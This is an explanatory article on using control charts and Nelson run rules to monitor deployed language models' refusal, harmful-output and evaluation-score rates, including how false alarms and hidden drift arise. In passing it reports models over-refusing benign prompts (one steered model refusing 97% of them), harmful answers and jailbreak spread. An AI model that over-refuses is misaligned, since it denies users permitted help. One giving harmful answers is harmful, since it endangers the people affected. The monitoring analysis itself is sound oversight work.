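# Using Nelson run rules to monitor a deployed model's safety metrics: false alarms from autocorrelation and combined rules

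## Control charts, the eight Nelson rules and the safety metrics they would watch

A control chart plots a measurement over time, with a centre line at the measurement's usual level and a limit on either side that a stable process seldom crosses. Factories have used them since the 1920s to decide when a machine or a batch of material needs attention. The Nelson rules are eight tests for reading a control chart, each describing a pattern of points that would be unlikely if the process had not changed. The statistician Lloyd S. Nelson published them in the *Journal of Quality Technology* in October 1984.

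Several writers have recently proposed using control charts to monitor large language models in public use. The operator of a deployed model can count how many requests it refuses each day, or how many of its answers are harmful, and these counts vary even when the model has not changed. Providers also update models after release and businesses fine-tune them, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out, yet reports of changed behaviour usually lack the error analysis needed to separate a real change from noise. A control chart provides a simple version of that analysis, but its usefulness depends largely on how often it gives false alarms.

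### Centre line, sigma and limits

Walter Shewhart devised the control chart at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) explained the idea with handwriting. When a person writes the letter *a* repeatedly, no two copies match, because the paper, the pencil and the surroundings all vary a little, but the copies stay within a range that distinguishes them from another person's. Shewhart called such unknown influences chance causes. An assignable cause is one that somebody can find and remove, such as a badly set machine. A process is in control when only a constant system of chance causes affects it. Its distribution is then not changing, so past data can be used to set limits for future values.

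*Characteristics of Shewhart Charts*, from the software company SAS, defines the centre line as the average of the plotted statistic when the process is in control. Sigma is the standard deviation of the plotted points in that same state. The upper and lower control limits are normally three sigma above and below the centre line.

Shewhart's opening example was a rate, like a language model's safety metrics. Inspectors recorded the fraction of defective pieces each month for two types of telephone apparatus. Type A averaged 1.09% defective, and its figures for May (3.01%) and October (2.80%) fell outside the limits, so Shewhart would look for a cause. Type B averaged 0.95% and reached 3.03% in February, slightly above Type A's highest figure, but none of its points fell outside the limits because its samples were smaller. Inspectors had examined 498 pieces of Type A in May and only 99 of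 Type B in February, and three defects among 99 pieces are much weaker evidence of trouble than fifteen among 498.

Shewhart chose three-sigma limits on economic grounds. Narrow limits lead people to look for trouble that does not exist, wide ones let real trouble pass, and he reported that three sigma had been an acceptable balance in practice. He insisted that no theorem could justify the choice and that the limits had to be judged by how well they worked. Part of his evidence came from about thirty telephone items, most made in very large numbers. Between 1923–24 and late 1926, as engineers traced and removed the causes of points outside the limits, the proportion in control rose from 68% to 84% and the average defect rate fell from 1.4% to 0.8%.

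In Phase I, the baseline period, the operator collects past points, investigates the odd ones and estimates the centre line and sigma, which set the control limits. In Phase II, which the textbook chapter *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* describes as real-time monitoring, the operator holds those limits fixed and compares each new point with them. A change during the baseline period distorts the limits and therefore every later comparison. Shewhart had 204 measurements of electrical insulation from a process that was not in control. The standard deviation of the whole set was 465 megohms, compared with 328 when he estimated it from the spread within successive groups of four. Limits based on the larger figure would have hidden some of the instability.

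A process can be "in control" at an unacceptable level. A model that gives harmful answers to 5% of a test set, week after week, is in control. Western Electric, the equipment maker for the Bell telephone system, treated control and acceptability separately in its *Statistical Quality Control Handbook* (1956). Its engineers drew the specification limits as arrows in the chart's margin and compared the process with them only once the chart was in control. Someone who monitors a model similarly needs both control limits and a maximum tolerable rate.

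### Refusal rate, harmful-output rate and evaluation score

All three metrics are proportions, and the denominator of each deserves as much care as the numerator.

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model refuses. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines it this way but calls it the "reject rate". Researchers often split it into two rates. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the refusal rate as the share of harmful prompts refused, and the over-refusal rate as the share of benign prompts refused.

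An experiment in the same paper shows how much the split can matter. The researchers pushed one of Google's open-weight Gemma models along internal directions associated with refusal and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. For one such direction, raising the strength from 10 to 100 increased the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 95% to 100%, but it also increased the over-refusal rate from 24% to 97%. A chart of the harmful prompts alone would have shown a small improvement while the model became almost useless for ordinary requests.

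The harmful-output rate is the number of answers labelled harmful divided by the number examined. An evaluation score here means the number of test cases passed divided by the number run. Google's developer guide *Run evaluations* treats results on a test dataset the same way.

The judge that does the labelling may be a person, another language model or a classifier, such as WildGuard in the Gemma experiment. A new version of the judge can move a refusal rate while the deployed model stays the same. Western Electric's engineers described the same problem in factory inspection. When the level of a chart of percent defective moves, they wrote, either the percentage of bad product has changed or the inspectors are "not calling the same things defective as before", and the reader of the chart should check both.

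### From one test to eight

Shewhart's chart had one main test, which was whether a point fell outside the limits. If the points are independent and normally distributed, each has a probability of about 0.0027 of falling outside the limits and raising a false alarm while the process is in control. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025), a study of factory stoppages, gives this figure.

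The average run length (ARL) is the expected number of points plotted until the first alarm. For this test on a process in control, the ARL is 1/0.0027, or about 370 points, so a chart with one point a day would give roughly one false alarm a year. If the mean then moves up by one sigma, the chance that any one point crosses a limit is still only about 0.023. The ARL is then 44, so a daily chart would take about six weeks, on average, to detect the shift.

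Patterns across several points can shorten that wait. Western Electric taught four tests in all its quality-control classes so that everyone would read a chart the same way. The handbook divides each half of the chart into three bands one sigma wide: Zone C next to the centre line, Zone B beyond it, and Zone A next to the control limit. Staff marked a point with an "x" if it fell outside the limits, or if it was the second of three successive points to fall in Zone A or beyond, the fourth of five to fall in Zone B or beyond, or the eighth in a row on one side of the centre line. The handbook also describes other suspicious patterns: fifteen points that stay near the centre line, eight that stay away from it, and long high-low alternations and trends, for which it gives no fixed count. According to a footnote, using several tests together detects a cause sooner when there is one but also produces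 more marks when there is none.

Nelson's 1984 list turned all of this into eight numbered rules, with fourteen points for an alternation and six for a trend. He also lengthened the one-sided run from eight points to nine. The arithmetic is short. If each point is equally likely to fall above or below the centre line, the chance that eight given points all fall on one side is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.0078, and for nine points it is 0.0039, which is much closer to the 0.0027 of Rule 1. (The ARL of the nine-point rule is not 1/0.0039, however. Neighbouring stretches of nine share eight points, so alarms come in clusters, and the expected wait for the first is 2⁹ − 1, or 511 points.)

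An invented example shows all eight at work. Each day an operator sends a model the same 1,000 prompts and plots the refusal rate. The baseline period gave a centre line of 10.0% and a sigma of 1.0 percentage point, so the limits stand at 7.0% and 13.0%. Zone C runs from 9% to 11%. The next 36 days bring these rates, in per cent:

- Days 1–15: 10.2, 9.8, 10.4, 9.7, 10.3, 9.6, 10.1, 9.9, 10.5, 9.8, 10.2, 9.5, 10.3, 9.9, 10.4
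- Days 16–23: 11.3, 11.6, 8.7, 8.4, 11.5, 8.8, 11.2, 8.6
- Days 24–36: 10.1, 10.3, 10.6, 10.9, 11.2, 11.1, 11.4, 11.3, 10.8, 12.3, 11.6, 12.4, 13.2

The patterns below follow SAS's *Standard Tests for Special Causes*, which keeps Nelson's numbering. The purposes come from Nelson's 1984 and 1985 comments, as reported in SAS's *Interpreting Standard Tests for Special Causes*.

| Rule | Pattern that raises the alarm | First alarm in the example | What the pattern was meant to catch |
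|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One point beyond a three-sigma limit | Day 36 (13.2%) | A shift in the mean, a wider spread, or a single mishap such as a measurement error |
| 2 | Nine points in a row on one side of the centre line | Day 32 (days 24–32) | A shift in the mean |
| 3 | Six points in a row steadily increasing or steadily decreasing | Day 28 (days 23–28) | A drift in the mean, as from tool wear |
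| 4 | Fourteen points in a row alternating up and down | Day 14 (days 1–14) | Two machines, operators or suppliers used by turns |
| 5 | Two out of three points in a row more than two sigma from the centre line, on the same side | Day 35 (days 33 and 35) | A shift, with earlier warning |
| 6 | Four out of five points in a row more than one sigma from the centre line, on the same side | Day 31 (days 28–31) | A smaller shift, with earlier warning |
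| 7 | Fifteen points in a row within one sigma of the centre line, on either or both sides | Day 15 (days 1–15) | Samples that always mix several sources with different means |
| 8 | Eight points in a row with none within one sigma of the centre line | Day 23 (days 16–23) | Samples that each come from one of several sources |

This series is neater than any real one would be, but it shows how the extra rules can detect a change before Rule 1 does. The refusal rate stays above its centre line from day 24. Rule 3 gives an alarm on day 28, Rule 6 on day 31 and Rule 2 on day 32, while Rule 1 gives none until day 36.

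Rules 7 and 8 can reveal how easy and difficult prompts are distributed across daily batches. If every batch contains the same share of each, but the operator estimates sigma as if all the prompts came from one source, the estimate will include the constant difference between the two kinds of prompt. The limits will then be too wide, and Rule 7 will detect that the points vary too little within them. If the batches are instead all easy on some days and all difficult on others, the daily rates will avoid the centre line and trigger Rule 8. SAS's version of Rule 8 allows the eight points to lie on "either or both sides" of the centre line, while Western Electric's older pattern has points on both.

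The numbering of the rules causes more practical confusion than their wording. Analyse-it's software manual, *Shewhart control chart rules*, matches Western Electric's four tests to Nelson's Rules 1, 5, 6 and 2. Other authors use different orders and run lengths. An alert labelled "Rule 4" may therefore mean fourteen alternating points in one tool and eight points above the mean in another.

Nelson recommended only Rules 1 to 4 for routine use, and put their combined chance of a false signal below one in a hundred. For charts of measured quantities, he would add Rules 5 and 6 where people wanted earlier warning, which he said raised the chance to two in a hundred. He reserved Rules 7 and 8 for diagnosing whether data came from mixed sources. Barsalou, an engineer writing on the blog of the statistics firm Minitab, gives the same advice to users tempted to switch on every test at once.

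For charts of proportions, SAS recommends only Rules 1 to 4, and Rule 2 only where the distribution is symmetric or nearly so. Refusal rates, harmful-output rates and pass rates are all proportions, so this advice excludes Rules 5 to 8 for all of them. Rule 2 is probably also unsuitable for a harmful-output rate close to zero, because most days will have no harmful answers and fall just below the mean, so long runs on one side will be normal.

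### What the false-alarm figures assume

The figures of 0.0027 and 370 rest on four assumptions, and the calculations for the other rules need most of them too.

1. The points are independent: today's deviation from the mean gives no information about tomorrow's.
2. The distribution is constant while the process is in control.
3. That distribution is roughly normal.
4. The mean and sigma are known.

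Independence matters most for the run rules, because if high days tend to follow high days, the series will produce long one-sided runs even when the model hasn't changed. The assumption of a constant distribution is doubtful for live traffic. *Continuous Production Eval*, a practitioner's post on tianpan.co, gives the example of a quality score whose baseline is 4.3 on Tuesdays and 3.8 on Sundays because weekend traffic leans toward lower-quality use cases. The fourth assumption, that the true mean and sigma are known, doesn't hold for a refusal rate. The operator has only estimates from a baseline period, and any error in them affects how every later point is judged.

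Rule 1's false-alarm probability of 0.0027 assumes that the metric is normally distributed. Shewhart relied instead on Chebyshev's inequality, which says that for any distribution with a finite standard deviation, at least 1 − 1/t² of the values lie within t standard deviations of the mean. For t = 3, that guarantees only eight points in nine, so without an assumption about the distribution's shape, the false-alarm probability could be as high as 0.11. Real metrics will rarely come near that bound, but the probability for a skewed metric can easily be far from 0.0027.

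Nelson put the chance of a false signal from each test at less than five in a thousand, but warned against treating these probabilities as very accurate, because the data might not be normally distributed or independent. He preferred to see the tests "as simply practical rules for action". He added that a process can be out of control without triggering any of the eight tests, though this seldom happens.

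### Proposals to chart language models

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) makes the fullest statistical case for this kind of monitoring. It treats trustworthy deployment as a problem of statistical process control. A deployed model's interactions form a dependent process, because users react to earlier responses, document collections change and tools feed results back. The operator computes a score Z from each interaction and watches the sequence of scores. Z may reflect safety, calibration or agreement with human corrections.

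In Xie's notation, the alarm comes at the first time t when a detection statistic W, computed from all the scores so far, exceeds a threshold b. The operator sets b to control false alarms under a reference regime. Nelson's rules fit the same form. For Rule 1, W is the latest point's distance from the centre line in sigmas, and b is 3. For Rule 2, W is the length of the current one-sided run, and b is 8. Nelson fixed his thresholds for a process with independent points, whereas Xie would set b for the process at hand and allow for dependence. Xie therefore proposes change-point detection, a family of methods for finding when a series moved from one distribution to another, and does not recommend run rules. Xie's piece is an invited discussion for *The American Statistician* and contains no experiment.

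Other researchers have used Shewhart's chart more directly. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists it among the methods for monitoring medical AI, with the mean and sigma taken from the period before deployment, and warns that charting many features separately creates a multiple-testing problem. In *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) reduce the state of a system of interacting AI agents at each moment to a single number. They compare fixed limits, which are set from an initial burn-in period and suit a stable baseline, with adaptive limits, which are set from the most recent points and suit a system that drifts naturally.

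Adaptive limits can also shift with the drift that the operator wanted to detect. The tianpan.co post recommends three-sigma limits for the refusal rate on a rolling seven-day baseline. If the refusal rate falls by a tenth of a sigma every day, it drops three sigma in a month. But each day it is only 0.4 sigma below the mean of the preceding week, so the chart looks normal throughout.

Nelson's rules themselves appear mainly in posts by people who build monitoring tools. In a July post, Kernel Crush (2026), the developer of one such platform, proposes applying eight rules to a model's quality scores and watching only the lower side, reasoning that nobody minds a sudden improvement. That is reasonable for a quality score, but a refusal rate can get worse in either direction. A fall on harmful prompts means more dangerous answers, and a rise on benign prompts means more users turned away.

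The vendor AgentSPC goes furthest in *Statistical process control for AI*, which recommends collecting 20 to 30 baseline observations and then applying the full list of rules in two tiers. In Nelson's numbering, the high-priority tier contains Rules 1, 3 and 5 and an eight-point version of Rule 2, while Rules 4, 6, 7 and 8 go to a weekly review. The company justifies this by analogy, arguing that model metrics, like factory measurements, have a stable mean and a predictable range under normal conditions. This loosely restates the assumptions of independence and constancy, and AgentSPC offers no measurements to support them.

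Elsewhere, AgentSPC shortens the one-sided run to seven points and says that its run rules typically give an alarm four to eight days before any single point crosses a three-sigma limit. Even on a series that meets all four assumptions, the gain depends on the size of the change. After a one-sigma shift, seven points in a row on the new side take about 15 days to appear on average, against 44 days for Rule 1. After a two-sigma shift, the run rule is slower, averaging about eight days against six for Rule 1. The shorter run also gives more false alarms. When nothing has changed, a run of seven appears after 127 points on average, or about four months of daily data, compared with 511 points for Nelson's run of nine.

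## Choosing what each point on the chart stands for

Before drawing a chart, the operator has to decide which answers to count and how often to plot a point. A point can stand for one day's sample of live traffic, one day's run of a fixed prompt set, or the evaluation score of a whole release. An operator could call any of these "the refusal rate", but each responds to different changes.

| Series | What moves it | What it misses |
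|---|---|---|
| Labelled sample of live traffic, one point a day | Users' requests, the model, its system prompt, safeguards, serving software, the judge | Failures on requests that nobody happened to make; which of the causes was at work |
| Fixed prompt set, one point a day | The model, its system prompt, safeguards, serving software, the judge | Changes in what users ask; failures on prompts outside the set |
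| Evaluation score, one point per release | The model, the test set, the test settings, the judge | Everything that changes between releases, and often the live safeguards |

Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, call this stage Phase 0, because it comes before the baseline period, and think practitioners and researchers give it too little attention. In Phase 0 the operator decides what to measure and how to sample it, and checks whether the measuring system is good enough.

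### Live traffic

Live traffic shows what real users receive, which is the best reason to chart it. But changes in what users ask can move the refusal rate much more than changes in the model do. Suppose 2% of requests are harmful, and the model refuses 98% of those and 0.4% of the rest. The overall refusal rate is 2.35%. If a jailbreak recipe spreads and the harmful share doubles to 4%, the rate rises to 4.30% even though the model hasn't changed.

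Suppose instead that users stay the same and the model gets worse, refusing only 90% of harmful requests. Five times as many harmful requests succeed, but the overall refusal rate falls only from 2.35% to 2.19%. With 1,000 sampled requests a day, sigma is about 0.48 percentage points, so this more dangerous change lowers the plotted rate by about a third of a sigma.

Separate charts for harmful and benign requests avoid this, but only about 20 of the 1,000 would be harmful, so the operator would need to sample suspicious requests more heavily. Sorting the requests also requires a classifier, and updates to it can shift both charts.

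Some traffic doesn't belong in the sample. Zwetsloot and colleagues give the example of social media monitoring, where analysts have to separate people's posts from bots' posts. For a language model, the traffic to exclude would be the operator's own test calls, or one customer's script that sends the same request ten thousand times in a night.

### A fixed prompt set

With a fixed prompt set, changes in what users ask don't affect the series. tianpan.co's *Provider-Side Safety Drift*, a practitioner's post, recommends sending between fifty and a few hundred borderline prompts to the production model every day. Some should be legitimate requests near the limit of what is allowed and others clearly prohibited, so that the operator can track over-refusal and harmful answers separately.

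The post is nearly right that, because the prompts never change, any movement must come from the provider, but the judge can change too, and the answers vary by chance. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, treat the answer to a fixed prompt as a random variable. They send the same prompt many times, each time through a new client with no earlier context, and estimate how often each kind of answer appears. In their framework, the step that sorts answers into kinds is part of the measurement and needs its own validation. They also concede that nobody can verify through a closed provider's interface that repeated runs are statistically independent, which the usual false-alarm figures assume.

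A fixed-prompt series can move even when the model's name stays the same. According to a post on tianpan.co, a provider's model ID covers only the weights, and the provider can change the surrounding software and the safety policy at any time. The post contains no measurements, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, confirms the part about safeguards. It wrote in its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (its published report on the model's tests) that its safeguards "undergo continuous improvement and refinement" and that their use often depends on the model, tool or app.

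The operator should send the fixed prompts by the same route as users' requests, with the same system prompt and safeguards, because safeguards can affect the results more than the model does. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, Opus 4.8 succeeded on 78.8% of tasks without safeguards and 1.0% with them. The older Opus 4.7 succeeded on 73.1% and 7.1%, so the newer model was more capable on its own but less useful to an attacker once the safeguards were on. tianpan.co describes teams whose evaluation kept passing while customers complained about new refusals, because it was testing an older version that nobody used any more.

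A fixed set is narrow, so a new kind of attack can work on every user's copy of the model without moving the chart. Adding the new attack to the set would change what the rate measures, so the operator should start a second series for it and leave the old prompts unchanged.

### A chart of releases

Developers already publish an evaluation score for most releases, so charting these scores takes little extra work, but the chart gains points very slowly. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a list of current and retired models, includes seven models from 2025 and sixteen from 2026, up to early December. The list has no column for release dates, but the IDs of the 2025 models contain a date, and every 2026 model except Claude Mythos Preview has an earliest retirement date one year after release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a product page, confirms this pattern for that model, which the company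 released on June 9, 2026 and will not retire before June 9, 2027. Claude Mythos Preview has no retirement date yet, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it is dated April 7.

That makes 23 models in 23 months. But the count mixes small, cheap models with large ones, and four pairs of models share a release date. The Opus line alone is a more sensible series, with eight releases between May 2025 and September 2026, an average of 71 days apart.

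| Requirement | Points | Time, all Claude models | Time, Opus models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 2 (one-sided run) | 9 | 9 months | 21 months |
| Rule 4 (alternation) | 14 | 14 months | 33 months |
| Rule 7 (points close to the centre) | 15 | 15 months | 35 months |
| Baseline, lower figure | 20 | 20 months | 47 months |
| Baseline, upper figure | 30 | 30 months | 70 months |

The baseline must come first, so collecting twenty Opus releases for it and then nine more for Rule 2 would take about five and a half years. Even at 2026's shorter average gap of 57 days between Opus releases, it would take four and a half years. The baseline of twenty to thirty points that AgentSPC recommends is also modest. Zwetsloot and colleagues write that a chart needs an impractically large baseline before it performs as if the operator knew the true mean and sigma.

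The main problem would remain even with faster releases, because run rules are designed to detect changes in a stable process and every release is a deliberate change. Anthropic trained Opus 5 to differ from Opus 4.8. The eight Opus scores are therefore not draws from one distribution, and there is no in-control state on which to base the control limits.

Outsiders cannot fill in the missing history by running new tests either, because Anthropic retired Opus 4 in June 2026 and Opus 4.1 in August. The company lists the loss of models for comparative studies among the drawbacks of retiring them.

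### Breaks in the published figures

Even the points that exist often don't belong on the same chart. Anthropic's system cards give two suitable rates, the share of harmful prompts that the model answered harmlessly and the share of benign prompts that it refused. The table takes both from Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1, its May 2026 card for Opus 4.8, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July. The 2026 figures are for the model without a system prompt.

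| Card | Model | Harmless answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of benign prompts | Comparable with the row above? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Opus 4 | 97.27% (±0.43) | 0.05% (±0.07) | (first row; English prompts only) |
| August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | 98.76% (±0.29) | 0.08% (±0.09) | Yes |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.7 | 97.43% (±0.13) | 0.31% (±0.05) | No: seven languages, refreshed prompts, new judge |
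| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 97.98% (±0.11) | 0.36% (±0.04) | Yes |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 97.46% (±0.13) | 0.35% (±0.04) | No: same model after "routine evaluation updates" |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 96.34% (±0.16) | 0.09% (±0.02) | Yes; the live safeguards also changed, but the figures exclude them |

Opus 4.8 appears twice, and the difference between its two scores measures the effect of updating the evaluation. Its harmless rate fell by 0.52 points between May and July, three times the combined margin of error, although the model was the same. That drop is about as large as the 0.55-point improvement from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 that Anthropic reported in the May card.

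Taking each model's score from its own card gives a fall of 1.64 points from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The July card, which scores both models the same way, gives a fall of 1.12 points, so about a third of the apparent decline came from differences in the test.

Anthropic had already changed the judge in May, from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6. The new judge used the middle of the scale more than the old one, which tended to score at the extremes, so it caught moderate violations that might previously have passed as harmless. Anthropic also replaced the model that plays the user in long conversations with a more persuasive one. A lower score on those conversations could mean that the tested model was weaker, the judge was stricter or the simulated user was more persuasive.

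Anthropic changed or dropped other tests too soon for them to be useful on a chart. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, published in February, introduced harder safeguard tests, but by May the company had dropped them because recent models scored at or near the ceiling. A set of malicious requests for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew from 49 prompts when Opus 4.5 was released in November 2025 to 61 in the summaries that Anthropic (2026) published in the autumn.

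These changes mostly improve the tests, and Anthropic sensibly accounts for them by rescoring older models in each new card. This allows a fair comparison of two releases, which needs a different method from run rules. On a control chart, however, each change of test set or judge starts a new series, so the longest series in the table has two points.

### Scores near 0% or 100%

A rate close to either end of the scale has little room to form the patterns that the rules describe. In November 2025, Anthropic gave four models the same 150 malicious coding requests. In order of release, Opus 4.1 refused 96.0%, Sonnet 4.5 98.7%, Haiku 4.5 100% and Opus 4.5 100%, and the company called the test saturated. Rule 3 needs six points that rise or fall steadily, but a rising series that starts at 98.7%, or 148 refusals out of 150, can have only three points: 148, 149 and 150. Rule 4 cannot give an alarm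 while scores stay at 100%, because two equal scores in a row break the alternation it needs.

Rule 2 has the opposite problem. In the July 2026 card, Anthropic reports harmless rates on child-safety prompts for five models. Four scored 100% and one scored 99.95%, for an average of 99.99%. If the centre line is set at that average, every perfect score is above it, and nine in a row would raise an alarm.

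When a daily rate is close to zero, the chart tends to have long runs below the centre line. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of benign prompts, so if an operator sends it 200 such prompts a day, about 84% of days will have no refusals. A run of nine such days will occur after about 25 days on average, rather than the usual 511.

The operator can prevent this by choosing harder prompts. On the Claude Code requests, the autumn 2026 models refused between 81.0% and 88.5%, which leaves room for the rate to rise or fall. Difficult tests tend to be expensive, though, and small samples make their results noisy. In Anthropic's long conversations about suicide and self-harm, five models behaved appropriately in 54% to 69% of cases, with margins of error between 9 and 14 percentage points.

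### Where run rules can be used

Run rules work well when the operator runs a fixed prompt set every day and the measured rate is well away from 0% and 100%. Each new model release starts a new series, but daily runs can still produce enough points for a chart. An operator who switched to every new Opus model would have about 70 points per model, with 20 to 30 for the baseline and 40 to 50 left to monitor. One who stayed with a single model could collect points for a year or more.

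Live traffic is a weaker candidate because the operator would have to separate harmful from benign requests, and then check that weekly patterns and autocorrelation don't produce runs by themselves. Scores per release are unsuitable for any run rule.

### Pinning the judge and logging versions

Pinning the judge means keeping its exact version, instructions and scoring scale the same for the whole series. A hosted model can be pinned only until its provider retires it. Anthropic's former judge, Sonnet 4, was retired in June 2026, 13 months after the date in its ID. Opus 4.1, which had judged the long conversations, was retired exactly a year after the date in its ID. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and an operator can use that time to run the old and new judges on the same answers and measure the difference. A provider can't retire an open-weight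 classifier that runs on the operator's own machines.

A pinned judge still needs checking. One way is to have it relabel the same few hundred stored, human-labelled answers every day. The deployed model has no influence on those answers, so any change in the results comes from the judge. Some variation is unavoidable. Anthropic's October 2026 API version no longer accepts the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is, so an operator who relied on a low temperature for steadier labels will have to average several runs instead.

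For every point, the log should record:

- the time of the run, the model ID and the API version
- the system prompt, the thinking setting and whatever the operator knows about the safeguards
- the version of the prompt set, and how many prompts returned no answer
- the judge's version and instructions

Even minor items on this list can have large effects. Opus 5 answered 96.34% of harmful prompts harmlessly without a system prompt, and 98.54% in Anthropic's consumer app, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. The operator should also keep the raw answers so that a new judge can rescore earlier days and the series can continue.

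### The sampling interval

Longer intervals smooth out noise and reduce autocorrelation, but they lose information, and Zwetsloot and colleagues warn against aggregating too much. Plotting one point per week removes the difference between weekdays and weekends, but Rule 2 then needs nine weeks of data to signal.

Shorter intervals don't necessarily detect a change sooner, because each point is based on fewer prompts. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 prompts a day and the refusal rate rises from 10% to 12%. If the binomial formula holds, a daily point has a sigma of 0.95 percentage points, and Rule 1 detects the rise in about five days on average. Hourly points would have about 42 prompts each and a sigma of 4.6 percentage points, and detection would take nearly eight days. The hourly chart is better only for large failures. If the refusal rate jumped to 50%, the hourly chart would probably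 give an alarm within the hour, while the daily chart couldn't show the change until the next run.

The timing of the prompts within each interval also matters. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend rational subgrouping, which means collecting samples so that a real change appears between them and not inside one. For a fixed prompt set, this favours sending all the prompts within a short period. If the operator spreads them evenly over the day and the provider changes a safeguard at noon, that day's point will mix old and new behaviour and move only half as far. But a short run at a quiet hour misses faults that occur only under heavy load, so an operator who suspects such faults could chart a second run at the busiest hour.

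The interval between points also affects how often false alarms occur. Rule 1 gives about one false alarm a year on a daily chart, but one about every 15 days on an hourly chart. Zwetsloot and colleagues describe a project on mosquito counts whose designers fixed the time between false alarms. They chose ten years for both their yearly and their monthly data, so the in-control ARL was 10 points for the yearly data and 120 for the monthly data. By the same logic, an operator who moves from daily to hourly points and wants no more false alarms than before needs an in-control ARL 24 times as long, or 8,880 points instead of 370.

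## Setting the centre line and limits for rates

The standard chart for a rate is the p-chart. The operator has to estimate only the average rate, because the binomial distribution then fixes sigma. Chen, Cheng and Wang (2023), in *A Study on the Laney p′ Control Chart with Parameters Estimated*, give the formulas. With p̄ for the average rate in the baseline period and n for the number of answers behind a point, they are:

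- centre line = p̄
- sigma = √(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)
- control limits = p̄ ± 3 sigma

For a refusal rate of 5% measured on 300 answers, sigma is 1.26 percentage points and the three-sigma limits are 1.2% and 8.8%. If the number of answers changes from day to day, the limits are wider on days with fewer answers and narrower on days with more.

Even when the binomial formula holds exactly, the false-alarm probability is rarely 0.0027, because a count of refusals can only be a whole number. For a rate of 5%, Chen and colleagues give an in-control ARL of 234 points with 100 answers per point, 423 with 225 answers and 279 with 350. With a small sample, the chart may also have no lower limit, because three sigma exceeds the rate. It has one only if n is greater than 9(1 − p̄)/p̄, which is 171 answers at 5% and about 9,000 at 0.1%.

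In *What About Charts for Count Data?* (1996), the consulting statistician Donald Wheeler lists four conditions for using the binomial formula. The sample must consist of n distinct items, and each item must either have the attribute or not. Every item must have the same probability of having it, both within a sample and from one sample to the next while the process is in control. One item having the attribute must not make the next more or less likely to have it.

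Refusals and harmful answers meet the first two conditions, but live traffic usually fails the third because the probability changes from day to day. A fixed prompt set also fails the third because the probability differs between prompts. Rare harms may meet all four conditions, but their counts are too small and skewed for three-sigma limits to work well.

### Live traffic and overdispersion

Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations a day and the model refuses 1% of them. The binomial sigma is 0.031 percentage points, so the three-sigma limits are 1% ± 0.09 points. If the true rate also varies between days with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, because users ask for different things, the daily figures have a total standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.031²), or 0.105 points. About 37% of days then fall outside the limits even though nothing is wrong.

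This is overdispersion, and larger samples make its effect on the p-chart worse because the binomial sigma shrinks as n grows but the variation between days does not.

| Conversations per day | p-chart limits, in points around 1% | Days outside the limits with nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±0.94 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | ±0.30 | 3.4% |
| 100,000 | ±0.09 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.03 | 77% |

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the true rate varied uniformly between 2.5% and 7.5%. The p-chart's in-control ARL was 128 points with samples of 50, 29 with samples of 300, and 1.9 with samples of 3,000.

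Bursts of related requests also cause overdispersion, because they break Wheeler's fourth condition. If each user who is refused tries nine more times and is refused each time, refusals come in groups of ten, and sigma is about 3.2 times the binomial value. The operator can avoid this by sampling one conversation per user.

Control limits for a rate can be too tight when samples are very large, a problem hospitals met before AI companies did. In *Statistical process control charts for attribute data involving very large sample sizes*, Mohammed, Panesar, Laney and colleagues (2013) warn that tight limits with most points outside them can lead users to take the wrong action. The textbook chapter *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* reprints their figures for emergency departments in Britain's National Health Service. Over twenty weeks, with about 280,000 attendances a week,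 staff saw 95.3% of patients within four hours. The p-chart limits are only 0.12 percentage points either side of that average, but the weekly rates ranged from 94.6% to 96.2%, and sixteen of the twenty fall outside the limits.

Laney published a correction in 2002. In Laney's *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, the main idea is to measure the extra variation instead of assuming there is none:

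1. For each baseline day, subtract p̄ from the day's rate and divide by that day's binomial sigma. Call the result z.
2. Take the absolute difference between each z and the next, and average these differences.
3. Divide the average by 1.128, which is the mean absolute difference between two independent normal values with a standard deviation of one. Call the result σz.
4. Set the limits at p̄ ± 3 × (binomial sigma) × σz.

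If the binomial formula is right, σz is close to 1 and the limits hardly change. For the emergency departments, σz is about 10.6, which widens the limits to 1.28 points on either side of the average, so all twenty weeks fall inside them. In the example with 100,000 conversations, σz would be about 3.3, giving limits of 1% ± 0.31 points. A σz estimated from 25 days has a standard error of about 19%, so any value between 0.6 and 1.4 is compatible with the binomial formula.

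An older remedy, which Laney traces to Western Electric in the 1950s, is the individuals chart. The operator treats each day's rate as a single measurement instead of using the binomial formula, and estimates sigma as the average absolute difference between successive rates, divided by 1.128. The chart is identical to Laney's when every sample has the same size, but its limits stay flat when sizes vary, so they are too tight for the small samples. Both methods underestimate sigma if neighbouring days tend to resemble each other.

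Wheeler recommends the individuals chart, which sets limits from the measured spread, for nearly all counts. If the binomial conditions hold, the measured limits will be close to the theoretical ones, and if they don't, only the measured limits will be right. He also thinks measuring the spread is easier than checking the conditions. The only advantage he grants the binomial formula is that its limits stabilise with less data.

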